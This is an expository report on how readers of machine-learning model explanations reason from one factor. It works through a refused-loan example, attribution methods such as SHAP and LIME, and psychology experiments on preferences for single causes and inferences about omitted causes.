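# Single-factor reasoning about AI model explanations, and how misleading explanations exploit it

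## What does it mean to reason from one factor in a model's explanation?

Lenders, courts and others use machine-learning models to score people, for example on how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or a released prisoner is to be arrested again. Such a model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes in factors (researchers mostly call them features), such as an applicant's income and debts, and returns an output, which is a score or a decision. A model can use many factors. COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130, as Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Hardly anyone could follow the whole calculation, even if the owner published it. People instead get a model explanation, an account of why the model produced its output, which is nearly always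 much shorter than the calculation.

A reader who sees only three factors, or only one, has to decide what to make of the rest. Single-factor reasoning means drawing a conclusion from one factor when several affect the outcome. When people use two or three, "few-factor" is the more accurate term. One factor does settle some cases, but many decisions depend on several, as in the following example.

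### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model adds up the contributions of four factors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the approval score. The lender's threshold is a score of 50%, or zero log-odds. The baseline is +0.5, or 62%, the score of an applicant who is average on every factor.

One applicant owes far more than average, and that moves the score by −1.2. A short credit history takes off another 0.9, and a run of recent applications for credit takes off 0.7. A good income adds 0.6. The total is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.6 = −1.7, an approval score of 15%, and the lender refuses. Setting the unfavourable factors to their averages, one or two at a time, gives these results:

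| Set to average | Log-odds | Approval score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.7 | 15% | Refused |
| Debt | −0.5 | 38% | Refused |
| Credit history | −0.8 | 31% | Refused |
| Recent applications | −1.0 | 27% | Refused |
| Debt and credit history | +0.4 | 60% | Approved |
| Debt and recent applications | +0.2 | 55% | Approved |
| Credit history and recent applications | −0.1 | 48% | Refused |

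Debt is clearly the top factor, but it accounts for only 1.2 of the 2.8 points against the applicant, or 43%, and the lender would still have refused if the applicant's debt had been average. Unlike the other factors, debt has to be part of any two-factor change that would reverse the refusal.

### Four forms of explanation

The simplest explanation the applicant could receive is a list of feature importance scores, which show how much each factor mattered: debt 1.2, history 0.9, applications 0.7, income 0.6. The scores are unsigned, so they don't show that income helped the applicant.

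Feature attribution keeps the sign of each factor's effect. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one common method. SHAP starts from the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case, and credits each factor with the change in expected output that comes from learning its value. In a model whose factors interact, that change depends on which other values are already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order of learning them. In an additive model with independent factors, each factor's credit is its weight times its difference from the average. For example, if the average debt is £10,000, the applicant owes £22,000, and each extra £1,000 lowers the output by 0.1, debt gets 12 × −0.1 = −1.2.

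In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe LIME, the other well-known method. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The fit minimises L + Ω, where L is the mismatch with the real model around that case and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, they set the penalty so that no explanation could include more than K factors, a limit someone chooses in advance. The resulting explanation is sparse, meaning it shows only a few of the factors the model uses.

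A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender that refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. This explanation names one factor, but several counterfactuals can be true of the same case, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that a varied set will often inform people better than the single nearest one. In the earlier example of a refused loan, a debt just under £5,000 would have been enough with nothing else changed. So would an income just over £53,000, if the average is £30,000 and each extra £1,000 adds 0.1. The statement about income is true, but income was the only factor that already counted in the applicant's favour.

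US credit law requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) write in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that these notices in practice give no more than four reasons, in phrases as short as "length of employment", and that lenders don't have to add how or why a factor counted. Official guidance offers lenders two ways to pick the reasons. They can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. This choice can change the top reason even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If people who only just pass owe £15,000 on average and are otherwise typical, then compared with them our applicant loses 0.7 for debt and 0.9 for short credit history, so short credit history becomes the top reason.

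Rankings of factors generally have this problem. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on such choices, which readers rarely see. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reader who reasons from the top factor alone may be relying on one that another respectable method would have ranked third.

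All of these examples explain one decision. Researchers call such explanations local, and call those that describe a whole model's behaviour global. It is easy to mistake one for the other. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a factor that matters greatly across the model may matter little in a given case, and vice versa. In the loan model, an applicant with exactly average income gets an income attribution of zero, even though losing their job would get the application rejected. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves the point in general form.

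For attribution methods with two common mathematical properties, a positive attribution does not in general mean that raising the factor would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the model is insensitive to the factor. The loan model is easier to interpret only because it is additive and its weights are known.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how often an explanation, used as a model itself, gives the same outputs as the model it explains. Faithfulness is whether the explanation names the factors that produced the output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that writers often use the two words interchangeably, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists two faithfulness measures among its fidelity metrics.

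Rudin illustrates the difference with a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, without race as an input. In the data Rudin worked with, both factors correlate with race, so a rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's outputs. The rule would have high fidelity but would name a factor the model does not use. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this error when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal record.

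Readers also can't assess faithfulness just by reading an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They say that showing a judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since each one is an approximation, and would rather measure faithfulness by degree than as pass or fail.

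One way to grade an explanation is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to the reasons that language models write for their own answers, with other language models as the predictors. Each predictor guessed how a model would answer a nearby case, with and without the model's written reasons. For most of the datasets, the nearby case differed from the original in at most two factors. Across 18 models, seeing the reasons cut the predictors' errors by 11–37%, but 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. Using nearby cases helps the test detect explanations that cite a proxy, like race in Rudin's example, because the proxy often stays the same while the factor that the model really uses changes.

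*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) holds that an explanation that omits secondary factors is less complete but still has fidelity (close to what this report calls faithfulness), as long as what remains is true. On this view, a letter that gives high debt as a reason for the refused loan is faithful, but one that cites unstable employment, which the model did not use, is not. Readers can draw badly wrong conclusions from either letter, though with the faithful one the error lies in their own inference.

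### From "a cause" to "the cause"

In logic, that step is called the fallacy of the single cause. It goes from "X contributed to Y" to "X was the only cause of Y". Bennett's *Causal Reductionism* gives the example of a driver who blames a squirrel when his car goes off the road. The squirrel did contribute, but so did his texting and drinking, which a policeman brings up. Bennett recommends talking more about "contributing factors" and much less about "the cause". Logically Fallacious' *Oversimplified Cause Fallacy* describes the practical version, which is to assume that because X contributes to Y, getting rid of X will get rid of Y. If the loan applicant acts on that assumption, he or she scores 38% and is refused again.

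Giving each factor its share, such as 43% for debt, avoids the fallacy for the loan score because the model adds the factors' effects. John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, distinguished causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, as with forces, from cases like the chemical union of hydrogen and oxygen, where the product has none of the properties of either. In many models, factors interact in the second way, and their shares depend on the rule for dividing the credit. Even for the loan, the 43% is a share of the push on the score, not of the refusal, which is all or nothing.

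"Single-factor reasoning" often refers to three different mistakes that readers of model explanations make. The simplest is to consider one factor and ignore the rest. Suppose the applicant receives all four signed figures, focuses on debt because its figure is the largest, and uses savings to bring the debt down to the average. The lender refuses again. The applicant might well have agreed, if asked, that credit history counted too, but didn't plan for it. The true result could be worse than 38%, because a new application adds to the run of recent ones. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about advice to raise one's income, because moving to a better-paid job also resets the length of employment.

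Another applicant might use everything in the explanation and still conclude that unmentioned factors played no part. This applicant's letter gives only high debt as a reason, so they infer that their credit history is fine, when it actually counted against them by 0.9. The inference has some basis, because US rules forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason, though neither the statutes nor the regulation properly define "principal". A list of reasons for refusal also leaves out factors that helped. An applicant who repairs both debt and history reaches 60% with their current good income but only 45% with an average one, and the refusal letter need not have mentioned income.

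The remaining mistake is to treat a factor that moved the model as a cause in the world. Recent applications lowered the score, perhaps because people in financial trouble apply to many lenders. Making fewer applications would improve the score without reducing the financial trouble. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish between asking why the system denied me credit and asking why I am not creditworthy. An explanation of the model answers only the first question. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues built a simulation in which they knew the true causes. Their model predicted whether customers would renew a subscription, and SHAP showed that reported bugs had a positive effect on the prediction. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering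 one had a negative effect. Keen customers used the product more, so they encountered and reported more bugs.

People can make this causal mistake however many factors they weigh. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to an office plant. Some participants were also told that an AI system predicted a low salary for him. Others were told this and given a counterfactual for every factor, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant. Those who saw counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. But they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than the people who knew only the prediction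 did, so the explanations seem to have shifted beliefs about what would raise his salary. Each group had only about 30 people, and a recommendation is an indirect measure of a causal belief. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. That reminder would not help the applicant who thinks the letter about debt is complete.

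## Do people prefer explanations that name a single cause?

An applicant who reads four figures and plans around one of them may have stopped reasoning early. People may also prefer single-cause explanations, even when a fuller one is available. Psychologists have tested this for more than thirty years, mostly with questions about illness and without AI. People choosing between rival diagnoses tend to favour the one with fewer causes, often even when it is less likely, but people judging how well a text explains a familiar event often favour the text with more causes.

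### One disease or two

In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about a woman who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Three of the possible explanations covered one symptom each: she had stopped exercising, she had mononucleosis (glandular fever), or she had a stomach virus. A fourth combined these three. People preferred the fifth, pregnancy, which covered every symptom by itself (described in Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*).

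*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) points out that a preference for a single cause could be sound reasoning about probability. If each of the three narrow causes had a 1 in 20 chance and they were independent, all three would coincide in 1 case in 8,000. Pregnancy could be 300 times rarer than any one of them and still be more likely than all three together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had collected people's probability estimates for the separate causes, and for every set of materials, the product of those estimates was lower than the estimate for the single cause.

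Lombrozo used invented diseases to separate simplicity from probability. Participants played doctor to an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else causes either symptom. Participants then picked the "most satisfying" explanation. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% picked Tritchet's syndrome. Of these, 39% justified the choice by saying it was likelier, 39% said that one disease was enough, and 17% appealed to simplicity.

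A second experiment, with 144 students, added the number of aliens out of 750 who had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 225 had Morad's disease and 210 had a Humel infection. If Morad's and Humel occur independently, the chance of having both is 225/750 × 210/750 = 0.084, or 63 aliens. The two common diseases together are therefore a likelier explanation of Treda's symptoms than the one rare disease, by 63 to 50. On these figures alone, the probability of the single-disease explanation is about 50/(50 + 63), or 44%, ignoring the few aliens who have all three.

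Each student saw one set of figures. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the other two varied. For five of the eight versions, the results were:

| Aliens expected to have both common diseases | Probability of the single disease | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 73 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 504 | 9% | 39% |

Only 18 students saw each version, so the individual rows are noisy. Across all eight versions, students' choices shifted with the figures about as much as they should have, but students started out favouring the single disease by a factor of about four (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the worked example, this bias changes the odds from 50 to 63 to 200 to 63, or 76% for the single disease. The two common diseases would have to occur together in 200 aliens for students to favour both explanations equally.

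The factor of four describes the students as a group, and it assumes that the share choosing an explanation matches the probability they assigned to it. A mixture of students who multiplied and students who ignored the figures might produce much the same result. Most of the students could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities, but those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the pair of diseases.

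Participants' preference for a single cause shrank when Lombrozo told them how many aliens would have the alternative pair of diseases. In the version where that number was 73, stating it cut the share choosing the single disease from 61% to 17%. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one cut the share only to 46%, a drop that could have been due to chance. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they aren't told how common the alternative is.

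In another experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals, and afterwards estimated how common each disease was. The single disease's true frequency was about 7%. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% for the other students. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. Their estimates for the other two diseases showed no such gap.

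### Counting root causes

When one cause can produce another, people who prefer "fewer causes" might be counting every cause in an explanation or only its root causes, the ones it leaves unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo tested this in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. In one version, Hummel's disease could cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, which together caused the symptoms of a patient named Treda. Participants could say that Hummel's had caused the other two diseases (three causes, one root), or that Treda did not have Hummel's and had developed the other two independently (two causes, two roots). They chose the longer explanation, with one root, 83% of the time. In a comparison version, Hummel's could cause only Tritchet's, so both explanations had a single root, and 44% chose the longer one.

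Those percentages come from 36 people, because nearly half of the 68 recruits failed comprehension checks. The result was supported by a larger experiment in which 291 people saw a series of 120 aliens, each marked with its diseases. When one explanation had fewer roots, people favoured it more than the frequencies justified, as if they had given it a 69% chance before seeing any aliens. When both explanations had one root, choices followed the frequencies.

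Pacer and Lombrozo looked at memory again in their third experiment. Some of the 168 participants estimated the frequencies before explaining Treda's symptoms, and others afterwards. Where the evidence did not favour the single-root explanation, people who had already chosen it misremembered the frequencies more in its favour. Choosing the explanation therefore contributed to the error, although people with poor memories may also have been more likely to choose it. In a last experiment, the preference for single-root explanations weakened when the root cause often failed to produce its effects. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a strong root cause is useful because people can predict a lot from it and because it is a good place to intervene.

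A loan applicant who receives a list of three unfavourable factors might accept all three and still reason from a single cause, deciding that losing a job led to the debt and then to the run of applications. That story may be true of the applicant's life, but the lender's model adds up the factors it receives, and job loss is not among them.

### The causes people name themselves

In *The Broad Reach of Multivariable Thinking*, Kuhn and Modrek (2023) had people write their own reasons rather than choose from a list. They asked 103 US college students whether young people who came to the country as children and now live there illegally should stay or go back, and to explain their thinking as fully as possible. Twenty-seven students gave a single reason, 33 gave several reasons for one side, and 43 gave reasons on both sides. The students were justifying a policy rather than explaining what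 causes illegal immigration, so the 26% who gave one reason doesn't measure how often people give single-cause explanations. In an earlier study by Kuhn and other colleagues, most adults gave only one reason in answer to the same question, and those who did tended to be more certain of their view.

The students also took a short test of causal reasoning. They read claims, such as that eating fish makes people live longer, and picked the strongest evidence against each from three options. Two options gave another cause of the outcome, and the third was that the supposed cause had failed to produce it. Kuhn and Modrek regard the third as the best answer, because a second cause need not discredit the first. Of the 21 students who mostly chose it, 18 discussed both sides of the immigration question, compared with 25 of the other 82.

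The researchers infer that many people assume an outcome has just one cause, so that finding another rules out the first. The test supports this less strongly than it appears to. The researchers accept that an expert might defend any of the options, because evidence for a rival cause can make the original claim less probable. The link to two-sided reasoning also did not appear in a second sample of 123 adults. Twelve of them consistently chose the third option, and most of those twelve argued for only one side, though usually with several reasons. Teenagers who practised with several variables moved towards the third option, so performance on the test can change.

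In other studies, people name fewer factors. Kuhn and Modrek cite one in which 24 coffee-shop customers explained why a middle-aged, married working woman from the Midwest had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Seventeen named only one factor. When asked about their own vote, 21 named only one, even after being invited to add anything they wanted.

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, had 201 people write explanations for events such as a university's very good year. Some participants read one fact about the year, that the university ranked in the national top twenty. Others also read that 90% of graduates would have a job or a place on a further course, and that the new students had excellent grades. The explanations named 1.26 causes on average for one fact and 1.29 for three. The additional facts were further effects to explain, though Kuhn and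 Modrek treat them as possible causes that people passed over. One cause, such as a large donation, could explain all three facts, so the low count fits the preference for a broad cause that Read and Marcus-Newhall found. It may also reflect how much people are willing to type in an online survey.

### When people want more causes

People who name one cause themselves can still prefer to read about several. Lim and Oppenheimer describe experiments in which Zemla and colleagues used real questions instead of ones about alien diseases. One question was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt, and another was that people were living longer and richer couples could pay the fine. A third answer combined the two. Of the 90 people who rated answers to six such questions, 75 gave the combined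 answers a higher average score than the separate ones.

The causes in a joined answer are compatible. Exempting rural families does not make it less likely that rich couples pay fines, so a reader can accept both. Each extra cause also makes the outcome seem more inevitable. But readers of a ready-made explanation may not ask whether each part is true. One suggested cause, that fewer deaths had kept China's population up, was doubtful because the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. An explanation of a model could likewise become more satisfying with each added factor, whether or not the model used that factor.

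Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event, which they call complexity matching. They asked 286 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be. The average was 5.59 for events described with three facts and 4.95 for events described with one. Another 253 people answered the same question about events described with two facts. The average was 5.67 when one fact was good and the other bad, and 5.15 when both were good or both were bad.

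In their remaining experiment, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. They found more complex explanations more satisfying, with each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale adding 0.52 points of satisfaction for events with three facts and 0.24 for events with one. However, nearly all of the explanations named one or two causes, and those rated more complex mostly described the same number of causes in greater depth. A long paragraph about debt alone might therefore satisfy a refused applicant.

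The answers offered also affect how many causes people choose. Earlier researchers told participants that coal sinks in water while wood floats, and asked whether the floating was due to the wood or the water. Most chose the wood, the only thing that differed between the two cases. In *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, Wang and Zhu (2019) suspected that the question had forced the choice, so they ran two experiments that offered "joint influence" as an answer.

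In one experiment, 80 Chinese students read about a boat that moved under a current and a wind. Half also read that the current alone had carried the boat somewhere else, so the wind was the only difference between the two cases. Even in that half, 75% credited the current and wind together, and 15% credited the wind alone. In the other experiment, another 80 students considered everyday cases, such as a stone that breaks a piece of glass when a piece of tofu does not. Students credited both factors together in 74% of answers when they saw only one case, and in 66–68% when they also saw a contrasting one.

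People can easily tick a joint answer without having to say how much each cause mattered. Wang and Zhu also expect people to return to a single factor when asked directly about a difference, such as why the glass broke and the steel plate didn't. An applicant who asks why the lender refused them and accepted a colleague is asking this kind of question, as is anyone who asks for a counterfactual explanation.

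### Two cues that pull in opposite directions

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer an account that makes room for both preferences. It starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. To compare explanation A with the combination of B and C, given evidence E, the rule is:

P(A | E) / P(B,C | E) = [P(A) / P(B,C)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B,C)]

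The first ratio on the right compares how probable the explanations were before the evidence (their priors), and the second compares how well they fit the evidence (their likelihoods). Suppose a plane crashed because either its landing system failed or its wings and engine both failed. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance and they are independent, the priors are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, which favours the landing system by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If the crash and smoke together had a 1 in 10,000 chance given a failed landing system, and were certain given the joint failure, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, so the explanation with two causes is now ten times as likely as the one with a single cause.

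People seldom have such numbers. On the "opponent heuristic" account, they estimate both ratios roughly from the number of causes, assuming that an explanation with fewer causes has a higher prior and that one with more causes fits the evidence better. Johnson and colleagues tested the two rules of thumb separately on 71 people (after exclusions), using elves in place of aliens. One group judged whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. The other group judged which of two elves, one with the single disease and one with both of the others, was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two), the averages were −2.19 for the first question and +1.41 for the second. The materials gave no figures that could have justified either judgment.

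The account also predicts when each cue should matter more. If diseases always produce their symptoms, as in Lombrozo's experiments, both explanations fit perfectly and only the prior is uncertain. When diseases produce symptoms only some of the time, fit is uncertain too, and explanations with more causes look better. In a test with 66 people, the average preference for one disease weakened from −3.81 when symptoms were certain to about −2.5 when each disease in the pair produced its symptom 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the single disease's figures so that both explanations fitted equally well, so under Bayes' theorem the preference should not have changed.

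Subject matter had a similar effect. People expect physical events to have few causes and social events to have many. In the largest of the experiments, 390 people explained patterns in things such as ultraviolet waves, crops, clocks and volleyball teams. Their average preferences, on the same scale, were:

| Causes produce their effects | Physical | Biological | Artefacts | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
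| Always | −2.76 | −2.59 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Sometimes | −2.15 | −2.15 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

The account explains why the preference for a single cause weakens, but participants in these experiments still favoured one cause on average in every condition. Johnson and colleagues found this puzzling for the social cases. When other participants judged priors and fit separately for those cases, they favoured neither explanation on priors and clearly favoured two causes on fit, which together should favour the two-cause explanation. The researchers suggest that the percentages in the later experiment may have discouraged people from using complexity as a guide.

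The preference for a single cause also depends on the number of effects to explain. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three arrangements of causes and effects in 544 adults. The preference was strongest when there were two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and it reversed in the remaining arrangement. A refused loan is a single effect that usually results from several factors combined, so Treda's case probably overstates how strongly people would want one reason for the refusal.

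People can also favour simplicity when doing so only makes them less accurate. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, showed 202 people ten dots scattered around a hidden centre and asked which of two shapes contained the centre. The best strategy leans slightly towards the less flexible shape, the one that could account for fewer patterns of dots. People leaned that way, though often by the wrong amount. When the shapes differed in their number of dimensions, the lean was more than four times the ideal. New participants then had the easier task of picking the shape closest to the middle of the dots, where any such lean is a mistake. They leaned much as before, while neural networks trained on this task showed almost no lean. Simplicity here means less flexibility, not fewer causes, so the study is better evidence that people like simple explanations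 in general than that they like explanations with one factor.

### From invented diseases to a refused loan

Invented diseases are useful in these experiments because participants have no opinions about them, so researchers can vary the number of causes while holding everything else constant. That is hard to do with debt or immigration. But participants have to work out which diseases are present, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) note that people may reasonably assume diseases are rare, in which case having one is generally likelier than having two. This reasoning doesn't apply to a faithful explanation of a model. The applicant's debt, credit history and recent applications are all on file, and the model used all of them. Adding credit history to the explanation therefore doesn't make it less probable, and a reader has no reason to prefer the shorter version on those grounds.

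The alien diseases also have no weights. Each one is either present or absent and, in most of the experiments, always produces its symptoms. Participants never had to judge how much each cause contributed, or account for a cause that pushed the other way, as income did for the loan applicant. So the experiments can't show whether someone who saw all four figures would weigh them or settle on the largest.

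Familiarity may also matter. Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 healthy people a simulated chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease, and gave one of four types of explanation. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65), but there was a hint of a difference for arteritis (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues warn against applying results from experiments on alien diseases directly to medical apps, partly because many participants in those experiments were students or people screened for literacy, while about one in seven people in the UK would struggle to read a medicine label. Pacer and Lombrozo's checks add to this problem because they removed around half of the recruits. Applicants who receive a refusal letter already have beliefs about debt, and they haven't been screened for careful reading.

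If the opponent heuristic account is right, people might want fewer reasons for a decision made by a lender's model than for one made by a loan officer. The model always gives the same output for the same inputs, and it is an artefact, while a loan officer's decision looks more like a social event. Both differences should make people more likely to prefer a single cause. This prediction comes from experiments on clocks and volleyball teams, and it would fail if applicants see any credit decision as a judgement on them as people.

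The instructions also gave Treda's doctors a complete list of what causes sore minttels and purple spots, so they could see every possible cause before choosing. A refused applicant whose letter mentions only high debt has no such list, and has to guess what it means that the letter leaves out everything else.

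## What do people conclude about causes an explanation leaves out?

Any event has many causes, so people who explain one usually pick one or two. Psychologists call this causal selection. A fire investigator names the match and doesn't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. People who hear this don't conclude that oxygen played no part, because they know how fires work, but the refused applicant doesn't know how the lender's model works. To conclude that credit history didn't matter because the letter names debt, the applicant must also believe something about how the causes combine or about why the explanation stopped at one.

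### What listeners learn from the choice

People often name the abnormal cause, one that is rare or breaks a rule. They attribute a fire to the lit match rather than the oxygen, for example, because oxygen is always there and a lit match usually isn't. Researchers long took this to be a general preference, but later experiments found that it depends on how the causes combine. People mostly name the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary, but lean towards the normal one when either would have been sufficient.

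Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether listeners can use this habit to infer what a speaker saw. In one scenario, balls A and B roll towards a third ball, and each has to get past a blocker. One blocker lets 80% of balls through and the other 20%. In some versions both balls must hit the third to push it through a gate, and in others one hit is enough. In the other scenario, two employees walk into an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants saw both causes occur and chose which one to give as the reason. They then learned that someone called Ben had watched a similar scene and named one cause, and they had to infer what he had seen.

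The 154 people in the first experiment knew whether both causes were necessary, but not which of the two was abnormal in Ben's scene. When they gave their own reasons earlier, 89% named the abnormal cause if both were necessary, and 32% if either was sufficient. Their guesses about Ben followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 (Ben's cause was definitely the normal one) to 100 (definitely the abnormal one), they averaged 85 if both causes were necessary and 41 if either was sufficient.

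In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was abnormal but not how the causes combined. They answered on a scale from 0 (either cause was sufficient) to 100 (both were necessary). The average was 74 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 when he named the normal one. In this experiment, 87% of people named the abnormal cause when both were necessary and 33% did when either was sufficient. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33), or 73%, that both causes were necessary when the abnormal one is named, which is close to the average answer of 74.

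When Ben named the unusual cause, listeners concluded that the unmentioned cause had been necessary as well, which is close to the reverse of single-factor reasoning. By the same logic, an applicant who owes far more than most people might take "because of your debt" as a hint that something else had to be wrong too. But Kirfel and colleagues' participants, unlike the applicant, knew that there were exactly two causes, that both had occurred, and that they could combine in only two ways. About three in ten recruits failed the checks on this and were excluded.

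Listeners also seem to assume that speakers choose causes the way they do. In the second experiment, 80 people had named the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal one when either was sufficient. Their guesses differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben named, compared with 31 points for the 44 people who had always named the abnormal cause. A listener whose habits differ from the speaker's will therefore read too much or too little into the choice. Speakers aren't fully predictable either. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 people had to work out what had happened as well as explain it. Their explanations showed the usual signs of causal selection but also departed from the theory's predictions in important ways.

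Even so, knowing which cause someone selected can be very informative. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to infer the rule by which random draws from urns determined outcomes. Those who learned which cause someone had selected came closer to the rule than those who saw only the draws and outcomes or who received other information about which causes were relevant.

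People who single out one cause don't necessarily deny the others. Wang and Zhu describe an earlier study in which people explained why carbon dioxide stays down in air while helium rises. Participants treated the carbon dioxide as a more important cause than the air, but 53% then explained the result as an interaction between the two.

Kirfel and colleagues discuss several theories of why people select causes in this way. One is that people name the cause that is the best place to intervene. If both balls are necessary, the chance of success is 0.8 higher when the unlikely ball is guaranteed to get through than when it is stopped. For the likely ball, the difference is 0.2. If either ball is sufficient, the figures swap. On this theory, a named cause is partly advice, and a listener who acts on it without understanding the rest will often do well. An applicant who reads a refusal letter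 this way will deal with the debt first.

### When one cause makes another less likely

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described a different way people come to doubt a cause. When several causes could each have produced an effect, people who learn that one was present become less confident about the others. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of a man who finds his lawn wet and assumes that his new sprinklers worked, until he reads that it rained overnight. The rain removes his reason for thinking the sprinklers worked, even though it doesn't stop sprinklers from working.

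A simplified version of the loan model shows how far confidence should fall. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has high debt or a short credit history, and nobody else. Each problem affects 30% of applicants, independently of the other. An applicant's friend who knows nothing more puts the chance of a short history at 0.3. The chance of refusal is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so when the friend hears that the applicant was refused, the chance of a short history rises to 0.3/0.51 ≈ 0.59. Then the friend learns that the applicant has high debt. High debt is enough for refusal, so the refusal is no longer evidence of a short history, and the chance falls back to 0.3.

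The probability of a short history falls back to 0.3, because three in ten people with high debt have a short history, just like everyone else. Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting probability "explaining away" and use "discounting" for a fall below it, though they note that many writers use the words interchangeably. A fall below 0.3 would require an extra assumption, such as that people with high debt rarely have short histories.

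Changing how the causes work changes the right answer. In each row below, the chance of a short history is 0.30 before the decision:

| How the causes work | Chance of a short history, after the refusal | After also learning of high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Either problem is sufficient | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Each problem leads to refusal 80% of the time | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Either is sufficient, and 60% of people with one problem have both | 0.71 | 0.60 |
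| Both problems are necessary | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row uses the noisy-or rule, which *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. Each cause has a separate chance of producing the effect, so someone with both problems faces a refusal with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. A second problem makes refusal more likely, so the refusal is still weak evidence of a second problem. In the third row, high debt is itself a sign of a short history. In the last row, the refusal already shows that both problems were present, so there is nothing to explain away.

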